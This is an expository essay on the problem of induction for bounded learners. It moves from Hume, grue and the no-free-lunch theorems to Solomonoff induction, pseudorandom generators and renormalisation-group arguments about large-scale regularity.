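# What the world must be like for induction to work: large-scale regularity and partial descriptions

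## The problem of induction for a learner smaller than its world

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, including future ones. People reason inductively when they expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because earlier loaves did, and astronomers do so when they compute next year's eclipses from past orbits. A computer program that has learned from labelled photographs to label a new one does something similar. Unlike a proof, an inductive inference can have true premises and a false conclusion, as it would if the next loaf were poisonous.

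Learners often succeed at induction, but they could not do so in just any world. If each moment bore no relation to the one before it, no method of prediction would beat guessing. A regularity assumption is a claim about the world's structure that, if true, makes some method of induction succeed. Philosophers have proposed such assumptions for centuries, mostly without asking how big the learner is. But every real learner is a bounded learner, with limited memory, data and computing time, and cannot hold a full model of its world. A bounded learner could not use some kinds of order that would be obvious to an unlimited mind, so the assumption needed depends on the learner's size.

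### Hume's argument

The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised the problem in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and gave a shorter version in the *Enquiry* (1748). The argument below is slightly simplified from the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*.

1. To get from "all the bread I have eaten nourished me" to "the next loaf will nourish me", one needs a further premise, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
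2. Only two kinds of reasoning could support that premise. Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, divides the objects of enquiry into relations of ideas, such as the fact that three times five equals half of thirty, and matters of fact. Thought alone can establish relations of ideas. Matters of fact need experience.
3. Thought alone cannot establish the premise, because it only establishes claims whose denial is a contradiction, and there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature will change.
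4. Experience cannot establish it either. Any argument from past experience to unobserved cases already uses the premise. "It has held so far" supports "it will go on holding" only for someone who already accepts that the future resembles the past.
5. So no argument supports the premise, and the inference about the next loaf has no reasoning behind it.

Hume attributed people's expectation that bread will nourish them to custom, a habit of mind that comes from repeated experience. He thought the habit served people rather well and did not think they should give it up. Later philosophers have mostly attacked step 4, some by arguing that the circularity is harmless and others by denying that all inductions share a single premise.

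### Grue

Even someone who dismisses Hume's challenge has to say what it means for the future to resemble the past, since it does so in some respects and not in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a person who has been under forty on every birthday so far but has no reason to expect to be under forty on the next one.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the difficulty in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". For some fixed future time *t*, an object is grue if someone observes it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody observes it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Applied to this evidence, the rule "what held of all observed cases holds of the next" yields two conflicting predictions about an emerald that someone first digs up after *t*: that it will be green,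 and that it will be grue, which means blue.

The definitions alone give no reason to prefer "green" to "grue", even though the definition of "grue" mentions a time. A community that grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue if observed before *t*, green otherwise) would have to define our "green" as "grue if observed before *t*, and bleen otherwise". To them, "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time.

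The trick also works for any sequence of colours the world produces. Somebody can define a colour word that applies to every item in the sequence, and nature is perfectly uniform relative to that word. The claim that nature is uniform therefore rules out nothing unless it specifies the respects in which cases resemble one another.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hume's step 3 leaves open whether logic could show that induction will *probably* succeed, on the grounds that the possible worlds in which it fails are rare. The no-free-lunch theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, rule out the most obvious version of this argument.

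The smallest interesting case has three points, each labelled 0 or 1. There are eight possible labellings: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. A learner sees the labels of the first two points and guesses the third. If it sees 1 and 1, only 110 and 111 remain possible. A rule that predicts the same label again is right in 111, and a rule that predicts a change is right in 110. Any other rule must also guess 0 or 1, so it too is right in exactly one of the two. The same holds for the other three pairs of labels, so every rule is right in exactly half of the labellings that remain.

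Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, describe a version in which the learner makes a prediction at every step. Each morning for three days, it predicts whether its oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether the earlier bowls were. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules, since a rule must give one of two answers for each of seven possible records of the past. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three, and three errors in one. This is because a rule never gets the same sequence of hits and misses in two different histories. On the first day the histories differ, the rule makes the same prediction in both, so it is right in one and wrong in the other. There are only eight possible sequences of three hits or misses, so each occurs in exactly one of the eight histories.

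The general theorem covers much larger problems. If every possible problem gets equal weight, all learning algorithms have the same expected accuracy on cases outside their data. Cross-validation is the standard practice of testing each method on data it has not seen and choosing the one that did best, while anti-cross-validation chooses the one that did worst. Wolpert (2020) notes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, as a result, anti-cross-validation wins as often as cross-validation over all possible problems, when wins are weighted by their size.

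The obvious objection is to the equal weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that it already amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and the three-point case supports their claim. For drawing balls from an urn, Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed instead that every *proportion* of white balls is equally likely. On that assumption, after *n* white balls in *N* draws, the probability that the next is white is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 2), so two 1s in a row make a third 1 three times as likely as a 0. In terms of the eight labellings, 111 gets a weight of 1/4 and 110 a weight of 1/12. Both weightings look impartial, but the first two labels are quite good evidence about the third under Laplace's and worthless when all labellings are weighted equally, so there is no neutral weighting to fall back on.

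Wolpert uses equal weighting as a tool and does not defend it as a description of reality. He concludes that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems it meets. He adds that knowing the distribution is not uniform does not show which algorithm to use, because cross-validation does better under some non-uniform distributions and its opposite does better under others. Grue raises much the same problem, since the claim that the world has structure supports no particular prediction until someone specifies the structure.

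A weaker result holds without any weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that, at least in most standard learning problems, every algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this for prediction in 1963. Given any computable rule for predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence by always writing down the opposite of what the rule predicts. The rule is wrong at every step, but the sequence is itself computable, so another computable rule predicts it perfectly. No learner can therefore do well in every situation where some learner could, and each one depends on the world having a structure that suits it.

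### Mill, Keynes and Russell on the structure induction needs

John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), argued that every induction assumes the uniformity of nature, meaning that what happens once will happen again in sufficiently similar circumstances. He knew that this was loose, and treated the general uniformity as a collection of many separate ones, each concerning its own kind of phenomenon. He thought they were united by universal causation, the principle that every event invariably follows some set of conditions. Russell, in *Principle of induction*, an extract from *The Problems of Philosophy*, interprets uniformity similarly strictly, as the claim that everything that happens is an instance of some general law without exceptions.

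Mill's principle assumes a lot about the world but gives a small learner little help. Mill took the cause of an event to be the whole set of conditions on which it depends, and that set may be enormous. Bertrand Russell argued in *On the Notion of Cause* (1913) that once the conditions are listed fully enough to guarantee the effect, they are so complicated that they will probably never occur again. Even in a world governed by exceptionless laws, then, learners might never meet the same case twice. Mill's principle needs a second principle, which he did not supply in general form, about how many of the conditions a learner can safely ignore.

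In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes observed that favourable instances can push a generalisation towards certainty only if its initial probability is above zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. To secure that initial probability, he proposed the limitation of independent variety, which holds that the properties of things come in a finite number of groups whose members always go together. For example, twenty yes-or-no features that vary independently allow about a million kinds of object. If five underlying yes-or-no factors fix all twenty, there are at most 32 kinds, and a learner who has met them all can infer many features from a few. Keynes also wanted the behaviour of a whole to follow from the separate effects of its parts. If every new combination obeyed a law of its own, knowing the parts would not help predict its behaviour.

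Keynes's assumption is more specific than Mill's, and it describes something a learner can exploit. Its weakness is that it only requires the number of groups to be finite. This is enough for his argument about probabilities, but a finite number can still be far more than a bounded learner could survey.

In *Human Knowledge* (1948), Russell replaced his single principle of induction with five postulates. He meant most of them to hold usually rather than always.

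1. Quasi-permanence: near any event, in space and time, there is very often another event much like it. This is what lets one treat a table as a lasting thing.
2. Separable causal lines: one can often pick out a series of events such that a few members allow inferences about the rest, as with successive positions of a thrown ball.
3. Continuity: where one event causes another at a distance, a chain of intermediate events connects them.
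4. Structure: when similar complex events surround a center, they usually descend from an event of the same structure there, as when many people in a theatre hear the same speech.
5. Analogy: if events of kind A have caused events of kind B wherever both were open to observation, then B probably accompanies A when only A can be observed.

Russell thought the postulate of separable causal lines was the most important. Everything in the universe may affect everything else, and nobody knows everything, so prediction from partial knowledge works only if most of those effects are small enough to ignore. Of the three writers, he came closest to asking what a world must be like for induction to work for someone who sees only a small part of it. But his answer is qualitative. He says "often" and "usually" without specifying how much a learner can leave out, or how much worse its predictions would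 be as a result.

### A learner that cannot store one complete hypothesis

The size problem is sharper in Bayesian learning, the standard mathematical model of learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a weighted list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations. It then shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted well. The usual guarantees that it ends up with the truth depend on realizability, the assumption that the true world is on the list with a weight above zero.

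Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that a learner inside the world cannot count on having a complete model of it. The learner is part of the world, so a complete model would have to include a complete model of the learner, with that model inside it. Even without this self-reference, the world contains too much detail to store. A liter of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and recording the position and velocity of each takes six numbers. No learner on Earth could store a complete description of the air in a bottle, let alone a list of competing descriptions of the whole world.

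A Bayesian learner predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis on its list, even when realizability fails. A learner's score is the sum, over all its observations, of the logarithm (base 2) of one over the probability it gave to what happened, so lower is better. If the learner starts with weight *w* on some hypothesis, its score will never exceed that hypothesis's score by more than log₂(1/*w*), however long the sequence. With a weight of one in a thousand, the total penalty is at most about ten bits. However, no theorem about the learner can establish whether the best hypothesis on its list predicts well.

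A learner whose hypotheses are all false may also never settle on one. For example, a learner might consider only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that the chance of heads is 1/3 or that it is 2/3. Each head doubles the odds in favor of 2/3 and each tail halves them. The excess of heads over tails wanders without limit in both directions, so the learner becomes nearly certain of one hypothesis, then nearly certain of the other, and never stops switching. Demski and Garrabrant list this oscillation among the failures, along with badly calibrated probabilities and unreliable estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causal structure.

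They also point out that a small learner might contain the right hypothesis after all, depending on what counts as a hypothesis. The laws of physics and the starting state of the universe could have a short description, and a learner could know it while being unable to work out more than a few of its consequences. Bayesian theory can't describe such a learner, because a Bayesian learner knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Either way, when it makes predictions, the learner has to work with much less than the full course of events.

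A bounded learner is limited by its ideas as well as by its storage. In *Large Worlds*, Huttegger (2017) takes up the statistician L. J. Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. A learner in a small world knows the full structure of its situation and lacks only some facts, while a learner in a large world has not anticipated everything that might be relevant. A bounded learner in a big universe is in a large world, so its list of hypotheses will have gaps it does not know about.

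### Coarse-graining

In practice, people describe the world in less detail. A microstate is a complete description of a system, and a macrostate is a class of microstates treated as the same. A coarse-graining is a rule that maps detailed states to less detailed ones.

Temperature is the textbook example. The microstate of the air in a sealed, rigid bottle consists of about 10²³ numbers. The temperature is a single number, the average energy of the molecules' motion from place to place divided by a constant, and an astronomical number of microstates share it. Temperature is still useful for prediction, because heating the air from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by very nearly a tenth, whichever of those microstates the air was in. This is a high-level regularity, a stable pattern among macrostates.

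Most coarse-grainings are not like this. One rule, for example, reports whether the number of molecules in the left half of the bottle is odd or even. It is well defined and compresses 10²³ numbers into one bit. But the answer flips every time a molecule crosses the middle, so knowing it now is almost no help in predicting it a second later.

The difference has a simple mathematical form. Let *F* be the law that carries a microstate *x* to the next microstate, and let φ be the coarse-graining. Prediction at the coarse level works if there is a rule *G*, defined on macrostates alone, such that

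φ(*F*(*x*)) = *G*(φ(*x*))

for all, or nearly all, microstates *x* that actually occur. In words, running the detailed world forward and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising first and running the summary forward. A bounded learner also needs *G* to be simple enough to learn and cheap enough to compute. Nothing in logic guarantees that a world has any interesting φ for which such a *G* exists, and it is easy to write down laws *F* for which every summary worth having goes stale at once.

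Choosing a coarse-graining φ also fixes the respects in which two states count as alike, and the grue example shows that induction needs these to be fixed.

### Which structure, and what entitles anyone to believe in it

Much of this literature conflates two questions. The first is what the world would have to be like for induction by a bounded learner to succeed. The second is what entitles anyone to believe that the world is like that. Hume's argument bears on the second question. It leaves open whether nature is regular and, if so, in what way.

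It is easy to confuse describing the structure that induction needs with justifying the belief that the world has it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), in its discussion of no free lunch, reasonably claims that induction provably works given a preference for simple theories and a general bias towards structured environments. It also claims that denying this structure contradicts our experience. This fails as an answer to Hume, because it appeals to experience to support the premise that arguments from experience rely on. Russell's postulates invite the same complaint. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that accepting postulates we cannot justify makes scientific method a matter of faith. He may be right, but the postulates could still describe the world accurately.

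In *The Ineffability of Induction*, Builes shows how hard it is to say what entitles us to expect regularities to continue. Suppose two books each completely describe a possible world and agree on everything up to now, but in one the regularities continue and in the other they collapse tomorrow. Our evidence fits both equally well, so a preference for the regular world must come from something else. A mild preference is also not enough. If the regular world has weight 1 and its rivals have weights *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, its probability is 1/(1 + *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …), which is zero if the sum is infinite. There seem to be uncountably many ways for things to go wrong (the next apple might fall at any of a continuum of rates), and a sum of uncountably many positive weights is always infinite. To believe in the regular world to any degree, one must therefore give zero weight to all but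 countably many of its rivals. Builes calls people who accept this dogmatists, but he is more sympathetic to the view that many of the irregular worlds are not really possible.

The question of structure is easier to study. Researchers can prove theorems about which learners succeed in which worlds, build artificial worlds and observe them, and, if they take the findings of ordinary science for granted, check whether the actual world has the features a proposal requires. The "dogmatic" weighting in Builes's argument has a well-known mathematical form. There are only countably many computer programs, and a learner can give each possible world a weight that shrinks with the length of the shortest program that produces it.

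## The view that one simple underlying law is enough

In 1964, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed weighting hypotheses by program length. His idea supports the most ambitious view of what induction needs, that the world only has to follow from a short program. A learner that favours short programs and keeps observing will eventually predict almost as well as someone who knew the law from the start. It doesn't have to know which details to ignore or which levels of description to use.

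### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior

The view needs a measure of simplicity. Pick a universal computer *U*, meaning one that can run any program that any other computer can run. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes *U* print *x* and stop:

*K*(*x*) = min { length(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

A string of a million ones has a very short program, roughly "print 1 a million times". A million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than a list of the flips, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of flips. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that among strings of a given length, fewer than one in 2^*c* have a program at least *c* bits shorter than the string. For ten bits, that is less than one string in a thousand. Weighting all strings equally,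 as in the no-free-lunch theorems, therefore puts nearly all the weight on strings with no short program.

Solomonoff's prior moves weight towards the rare strings that have one. To picture it, feed *U* coin flips in place of a program. The prior probability of *x* is the chance that the output begins with *x*:

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length(*p*))

The sum runs over every input *p* that makes the output begin with *x*, except those that extend a shorter input that already does so. Each extra bit halves an input's contribution.

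A closely related recipe, which is easier to work with, lists every computable hypothesis μ and gives it the weight 2^(−*K*(μ)), where *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that calculates μ's probabilities. Some of these hypotheses involve chance, such as "each bit is 1 with probability 1/3", which has a short program even though a typical sequence it generates does not. By convention, no valid program is the opening part of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. Every computable world is on the list, so realizability holds in all of them.

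### The bound on prediction errors

Suppose that the true distribution is μ. At step *t*, let μₜ be the true probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far, and let *M*ₜ be the learner's probability. Solomonoff published a proof in 1978 that

Σ E[(*M*ₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2)/2 × *K*(μ)

Here the sum runs over infinitely many steps, and E is the average over the sequences that μ might produce. The short proof follows *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) except in its last step.

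1. The learner's probability for a string *x* is a weighted sum over all hypotheses. One term in the sum belongs to μ, so *M*(*x*) is at least 2^(−*K*(μ)) × μ(*x*).
2. The logarithm of μ(*x*)/*M*(*x*) therefore never exceeds *K*(μ) × ln 2, however long *x* grows.
3. The average of that logarithm is a sum with one term per step. Each term is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far the learner's probabilities for the next bit are from the true ones.
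4. For a single bit, the relative entropy is at least 2(*M*ₜ − μₜ)². Dividing by two gives the bound.

If the shortest program for μ has 1,000 bits, the total is at most 1,000 × 0.3466, or about 347, over an infinite future. The squared errors can only stay within that limit if the errors shrink towards zero. A learner whose probabilities were wrong by 0.1 at every step would add 0.01 each time and pass the limit after about 34,700 steps. On average, therefore, errors of 0.1 or more can occur at most about 34,700 times, and errors of 0.5 or more at most about 1,400 times.

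The bound does not give a time by which the errors stop. A short program can generate "ones for the first 10¹⁰⁰ steps, then zeros", and after any number of ones that anybody could observe, the learner would still have a large error ahead of it.

In a world without chance, we can count the learner's wrong guesses. Its total logarithmic score, from the previous section, is at most *K*(μ) bits. If the learner always guesses the likelier bit, each wrong guess means that it gave the true bit a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit to the score. So in a world with a 1,000-bit program, the learner makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses in total. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* also puts the number of errors at the order of the complexity.

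Hardly any rule could do much better. Averaged over the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ worlds that begin with 1,000 arbitrary bits and continue with zeros, every rule gets 500 of the first 1,000 bits wrong. Hutter uses a counting argument to show that, for most μ, errors proportional to μ's complexity are unavoidable.

He also argues that the prior removes an oddity in Laplace's rule. After 1,000 black ravens and no others, Laplace's rule gives a 99.9% chance that the next raven is black, but only about a 50% chance that the next 1,000 all are. The chance that every raven in an endless series is black is zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. If half the initial weight instead goes to the law that all ravens are black, and the other half follows Laplace, then 1,000 black ravens raise the law's probability to 1001/1002. Solomonoff's prior gives every computable law some initial weight, so evidence can confirm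 any of them.

This case is strong because the bound is a theorem, it doesn't assume that observations are independent or that the world settles into a steady state, and physicists do write their basic laws compactly. But a compact law does not by itself make *K*(μ) small. Since μ is a distribution over what this learner observes, its program must also specify where the learner is in the world, and either a starting state or a probability distribution over starting states. This extra information matters because *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* presents the squared-error bound as the key result justifying the method for long sequences of low complexity.

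### Simple in which language?

The value of *K* depends on the choice of *U*, which amounts to a choice of programming language. Defenders reply with the invariance theorem. Any universal computer can run a translator for any other, so switching languages changes the complexity of a string by at most the length of a translator, which is the same for all strings. If a 1,000-bit translator is enough, the switch raises the bound on squared error by at most 347.

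But the constant has no upper limit. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, shows that for any finite set of hypotheses that fit the data so far, some universal language ranks them by simplicity in any order we choose. A language could have "grue" as a built-in command and need a longer program for "green". We can't settle the order by choosing the simplest language, because each language is simplest by its own measure, on which all the others need a translator.

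Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that each side is partly right. For any two fixed languages, the difference in complexity per bit goes to zero as the sequence gets longer. But if the sequence is fixed first, the difference can be any size, depending on which languages are then chosen. A learner with a finite record is in this second situation.

Some defenders have gone further and taken the bound to justify Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. Their argument, as Sterkenburg (2016) reconstructs it in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, is that Solomonoff's predictors favour simplicity and are reliable in essentially every case, so favouring simplicity is reliable.

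His objection relies on a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, which proves that two classes of predictors are identical. Predictors in the first class come from feeding coin flips to some universal machine. Those in the second come from spreading weight, by any effective rule, over all effective hypotheses, where "effective" means roughly that a computer can approximate the probabilities from below. So a predictor's supposed bias toward simplicity is the assumption that an effective process generates the data, and "essentially every case" means every case in which that assumption is true. The argument then shows only that predictors built on the assumption of an effective source are reliable when the source is effective. Any Bayesian learner with a countable list of hypotheses has the same sort of guarantee for those hypotheses, whether or not it weights them by simplicity.

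This seems right, and it defeats the argument for Occam's razor. The bound still holds as a conditional claim about which worlds suit which learners. In that form, the view assumes that a computable process generates the learner's observations, and that this process has a short program in the learner's own language. Sterkenburg sees little reason to treat the first assumption as a constraint on nature, and finds computability more natural as a limit on the prediction methods people can design. The second assumption matters more in practice, because it separates a world where the learner makes 1,000 mistakes from one where it makes 10³⁰.

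### The ideal learner is uncomputable

No computer can run Solomonoff's learner. Finding the shortest program for a string requires knowing which shorter programs will eventually print it and which will run forever, and no algorithm can determine that in general. Putnam's construction from the previous section leads to the same result. It shows that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, so Solomonoff's learner, which succeeds on all of them, cannot be computable.

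Solomonoff nevertheless thought the ideal predictor could serve as a "gold standard" for real learners to approximate, for instance by cutting off every program after a fixed number of steps. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg objects that any usable approximation is itself a computable predictor, so it fails on some computable sequence and loses the one property that made the ideal attractive. He also argues that the advice to approximate gives almost no guidance, because any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and cut-off.

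In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth combined the problems of language and computability into a dilemma, which Sterkenburg summarises. A defender of Solomonoff induction can say that the choice of language eventually stops mattering, since two Solomonoff learners with different languages will almost surely come to agree if a computable process generates their data. The defender can also answer the charge of uncomputability by pointing to approximations. But each computable approximation gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and different approximations can rule out different sequences, so nothing guarantees that they will ever agree. The defender must therefore choose between guaranteed agreement among learners that nobody can run and usable learners whose starting language may always matter.

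The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who claims the prior is objective. It is less serious for someone who treats the choice of language as part of what the learner already believes, as Solomonoff did in his later writings. That person has to accept that success depends on how well the language fits the world, but can still claim that a learner with a suitable language will do well in a simple world.

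Even that claim is doubtful for a bounded learner. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, too many to try even if each ran in an instant. The learner would need a better way to search, and for some simple laws probably none exists.

### A simple law that no feasible learner can find

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random key into a longer string that no feasible computation can tell apart from coin flips. Cryptographers make "feasible" precise as polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length *k*. Let *G* be a fast program that turns a key of *k* bits into *n* bits, with *n* larger than *k*. It is a pseudorandom generator if every polynomial-time test *D*, which reads a string and answers 0 or 1, satisfies

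| Pr[*D*(*G*(*s*)) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*u*) = 1] | < negl(*k*)

where *s* is a random key, *u* is a string of *n* coin flips, and negl(*k*) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/*k*^*c* for every *c*. In words, the test gives the answer 1 almost equally often for both kinds of string.

The definition has a direct consequence for induction. As Finzi and colleagues recount, the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that it is equivalent to saying that no polynomial-time predictor that has seen the earlier bits can guess the next one more than negligibly better than chance. One direction is easy to see, because a predictor that beat chance would also work as a test if one ran it along a string and counted how often it was right.

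Suppose a world's history is the output of such a generator, with a 256-bit key and a 2,000-bit program. The whole history follows from about 2,300 bits, so Solomonoff's learner would make at most about 2,300 wrong guesses. That limit doesn't help a bounded learner, which would get about half its guesses wrong for as long as it could keep watching, even if it knew the generator's design and lacked only the key. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, and trying them all at a billion billion per second would take more than 10⁵¹ years.

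The example relies on unproved assumptions. Finzi and colleagues describe such generators as conjectured, and a proof that they exist would also prove that P and NP differ, which is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. The question "Does any key produce this string?" is in NP, because anyone given the key can run the generator and compare. If P and NP were the same, a computer could answer the question quickly. The answer would be "yes" for every string the generator produces and "no" for most strings of coin flips (at least if the output is several bits longer than the key), so the generator would fail the test. The definition also concerns only what happens as keys get longer, so it doesn't imply that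 a particular generator with a 256-bit key is secure. People assume that a given generator is secure because cryptographers have tried hard to break such designs and failed.

If those assumptions hold, as most cryptographers expect, a short underlying law is not enough for a bounded learner. A defender might reply that nature, unlike a cipher, is not designed to hide a key, which may be true but is a further claim about the world that does not follow from the law being short.

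A bounded learner can still predict well if we change the example slightly. Suppose that it sees one bit for each successive group of three bits from the generator, a 0 if all three are 0 and a 1 otherwise. About 87.5% of the bits it sees are then 1s. The learner can discover this and be right about that often by guessing 1 every time. It can't do noticeably better, and it can't tell its world from one where a biased coin produces the bits. It can learn how frequent the 1s are without making any progress towards the underlying law.

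### Charging for time as well as length

One natural repair is to count a program's running time as part of its complexity. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, defined such a measure:

*Kt*(*x*) = min { length(*p*) + log₂ time(*p*) }

Here time(*p*) is the number of steps *p* takes to print *x*. A program that runs a million times longer than another has about 20 bits added. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, applies a similar penalty to the prior probabilities, roughly by dividing a program's weight by its running time.

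Levin's measure is computable, unlike Kolmogorov's. The program that just lists *x* gives an upper bound on the measure for *x*. Any program that scores lower must be shorter than that bound and finish within a known number of steps, so there are finitely many cases to check. Counting running time also lowers the weight of laws that are short but would take absurdly long to run. This is useful because a law whose consequences nobody can compute doesn't help with prediction.

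But a pseudorandom generator is fast. If it takes a billion steps to produce the observed history, Levin's penalty for running time adds only 30 bits to the 2,300 or so, and the true law keeps a high weight. The hard part is finding the key, and the penalty covers only the time needed to run the program once the key is known. Levin also devised a search procedure that gives each program a share of computing time according to its length. It finds any given program *p* within roughly 2^length(*p*) times *p*'s own running time. If the program contains a 256-bit key, the first factor alone makes the search infeasible.

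Putnam's argument also applies when computing time is limited. If a predictor runs in polynomial time, then the sequence whose every bit is the opposite of its prediction can also be computed in polynomial time, by running the predictor once for each bit. So any predictor that succeeds on every polynomial-time sequence must take longer than polynomial time. Whatever the limit, a learner that works within it cannot learn to predict all the worlds whose laws run within it. A regularity assumption for bounded learners has to restrict how hard the law is to find, as well as its length and running time.

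### How simple are real data?

The actual world might still be simple in a way that learners can use. Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2023 that data from real problems has low complexity far more often than it would by chance, and that neural networks, the programs behind most of today's machine learning, are also biased toward low complexity.

Mingard and colleagues reported a more direct measurement of that preference in 2025, which Sterkenburg examines in his 2026 chapter. They drew a network's internal settings at random and recorded which function from bits to a single bit the network computed. Simple functions turned up far more often than complex ones. A function's probability fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus its complexity, and changing how the settings were drawn had little effect. Since Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, they estimated complexity with a measure based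 on Lempel–Ziv compression, a standard method for shrinking files. They suggested that the match between the networks' preference for simplicity and the structure of real data would help explain why such networks predict well on new cases, and pointed to a resemblance to Solomonoff induction.

Sterkenburg accepts that the finding is interesting and possibly significant, but he disputes the link to Solomonoff. He argues that a preference for what counts as simple under one compression method is one bias among many, and that calling it a proxy for a universal prior explains nothing further. The useful question is which kinds of data suit that bias.

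Pseudorandom generators strengthen his objection. Lempel–Ziv compression works by finding repeated stretches, so it would not shorten a good generator's output, even though that output has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity. Evidence that real data suit such networks is therefore evidence that the data contain patterns that a procedure can find with little computation. Such patterns are more useful to a bounded learner than a short underlying law, and data can have either without the other.

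Two of Goldblum's co-authors, Marc Finzi and Andrew Gordon Wilson, have since moved in this direction. Finzi, Qiu and others argue that Kolmogorov complexity is the wrong measure of what such a learner can extract from data, because it assumes unlimited computing power. They propose a replacement, epiplexity, that takes the observer's limits into account. By Kolmogorov's measure, a generator's output contains almost no information beyond what is in its program and key, but every bit of it is new to an observer who lacks the key and has limited time.

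## The view that small details drop out at large scales

A learner that sees pseudorandom bits only in groups of three can predict them fairly well without knowing anything about the key. Similarly, physicists and engineers can often predict large-scale behaviour without knowing the small-scale details. To predict how water flows through a pipe, they need its density and viscosity, but not the angle between the bonds in a water molecule. They can also model a superconductor without using string theory. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) attribute much of the success of science to the fact that large-scale behaviour is almost independent of small-scale detail.

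If this view is right, induction could work at large scales even if the underlying law were very long or impossible for any feasible learner to find. Russell left open how much a learner could ignore, but physicists can often calculate how fast a detail's influence shrinks as they describe a system at larger scales.

### Renormalisation

The method for this is the renormalisation group, which the physicists Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson developed in the 1960s and 1970s. One round goes as follows.

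1. Group the parts of the system into blocks.
2. Replace each block with a single summary, such as the sum or the majority value of its parts.
3. Rescale, so that the blocks have the same spacing and units as the original parts.
4. Work out the law that the summaries follow, and compare its parameters with those of the original law.

Physicists then repeat the procedure on the new system. They call a detail relevant if the parameter that represents it grows from round to round, irrelevant if the parameter shrinks, and marginal if it stays the same. A fixed point is a law that doesn't change from one round to the next. Laws that differ only in irrelevant details approach the same fixed point.

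### Adding copies of a random quantity

In the simplest example, the "law" is the probability distribution of one random quantity *X*. Each round replaces *X* with the sum of two independent copies of it, divided by the square root of two, so ten rounds combine 1,024 copies of the original.

To see what survives, we can describe the distribution by its cumulants, a list of numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth mostly reflects how heavy its tails are. They are the coefficients in the series

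ln E[*e*^(*sX*)] = κ₁*s* + κ₂*s*²/2! + κ₃*s*³/3! + …

A round changes them in a simple way.

1. For independent copies *X* and *X*′, the average of *e*^(*s*(*X* + *X*′)) is the product of the two separate averages. Its logarithm is therefore twice the logarithm for *X* alone, so adding the copies doubles every cumulant.
2. Dividing by √2 replaces *s* with *s*/√2, which multiplies the coefficient of *s*^*n* by 2^(−*n*/2).
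3. The whole round therefore multiplies the *n*-th cumulant by 2^(1−*n*/2).

Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025) give the same rule in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*. Skewness is the third cumulant divided by the variance to the power 3/2, and excess kurtosis is the fourth divided by the variance squared. The variance doesn't change, so skewness and excess kurtosis shrink at the same rates as the third and fourth cumulants.

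| Quantity | Factor per round | Factor after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.41 | 32 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Skewness | 0.71 | 1/32 |
| Excess kurtosis | 0.5 | 1/1024 |

Suppose that *X* is the time until a radioactive atom decays, in units that make the mean and variance both 1. Its distribution is lopsided, with a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6. After ten rounds, these fall to about 0.06 and 0.006. Now suppose instead that *X* is the payout from a coin flip that pays 0 or 2. The mean and variance are again 1, but the skewness is 0 and the excess kurtosis is −2. After ten rounds, the excess kurtosis is about −0.002. The two distributions started with the same mean and variance but very different shapes, and after ten rounds they are nearly identical.

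They approach the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, whose cumulants beyond the second are all zero. This result is the central limit theorem, which *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* derives as convergence to a fixed point. The theorem only requires the variance to be finite, so it holds even when some higher cumulants are not finite.

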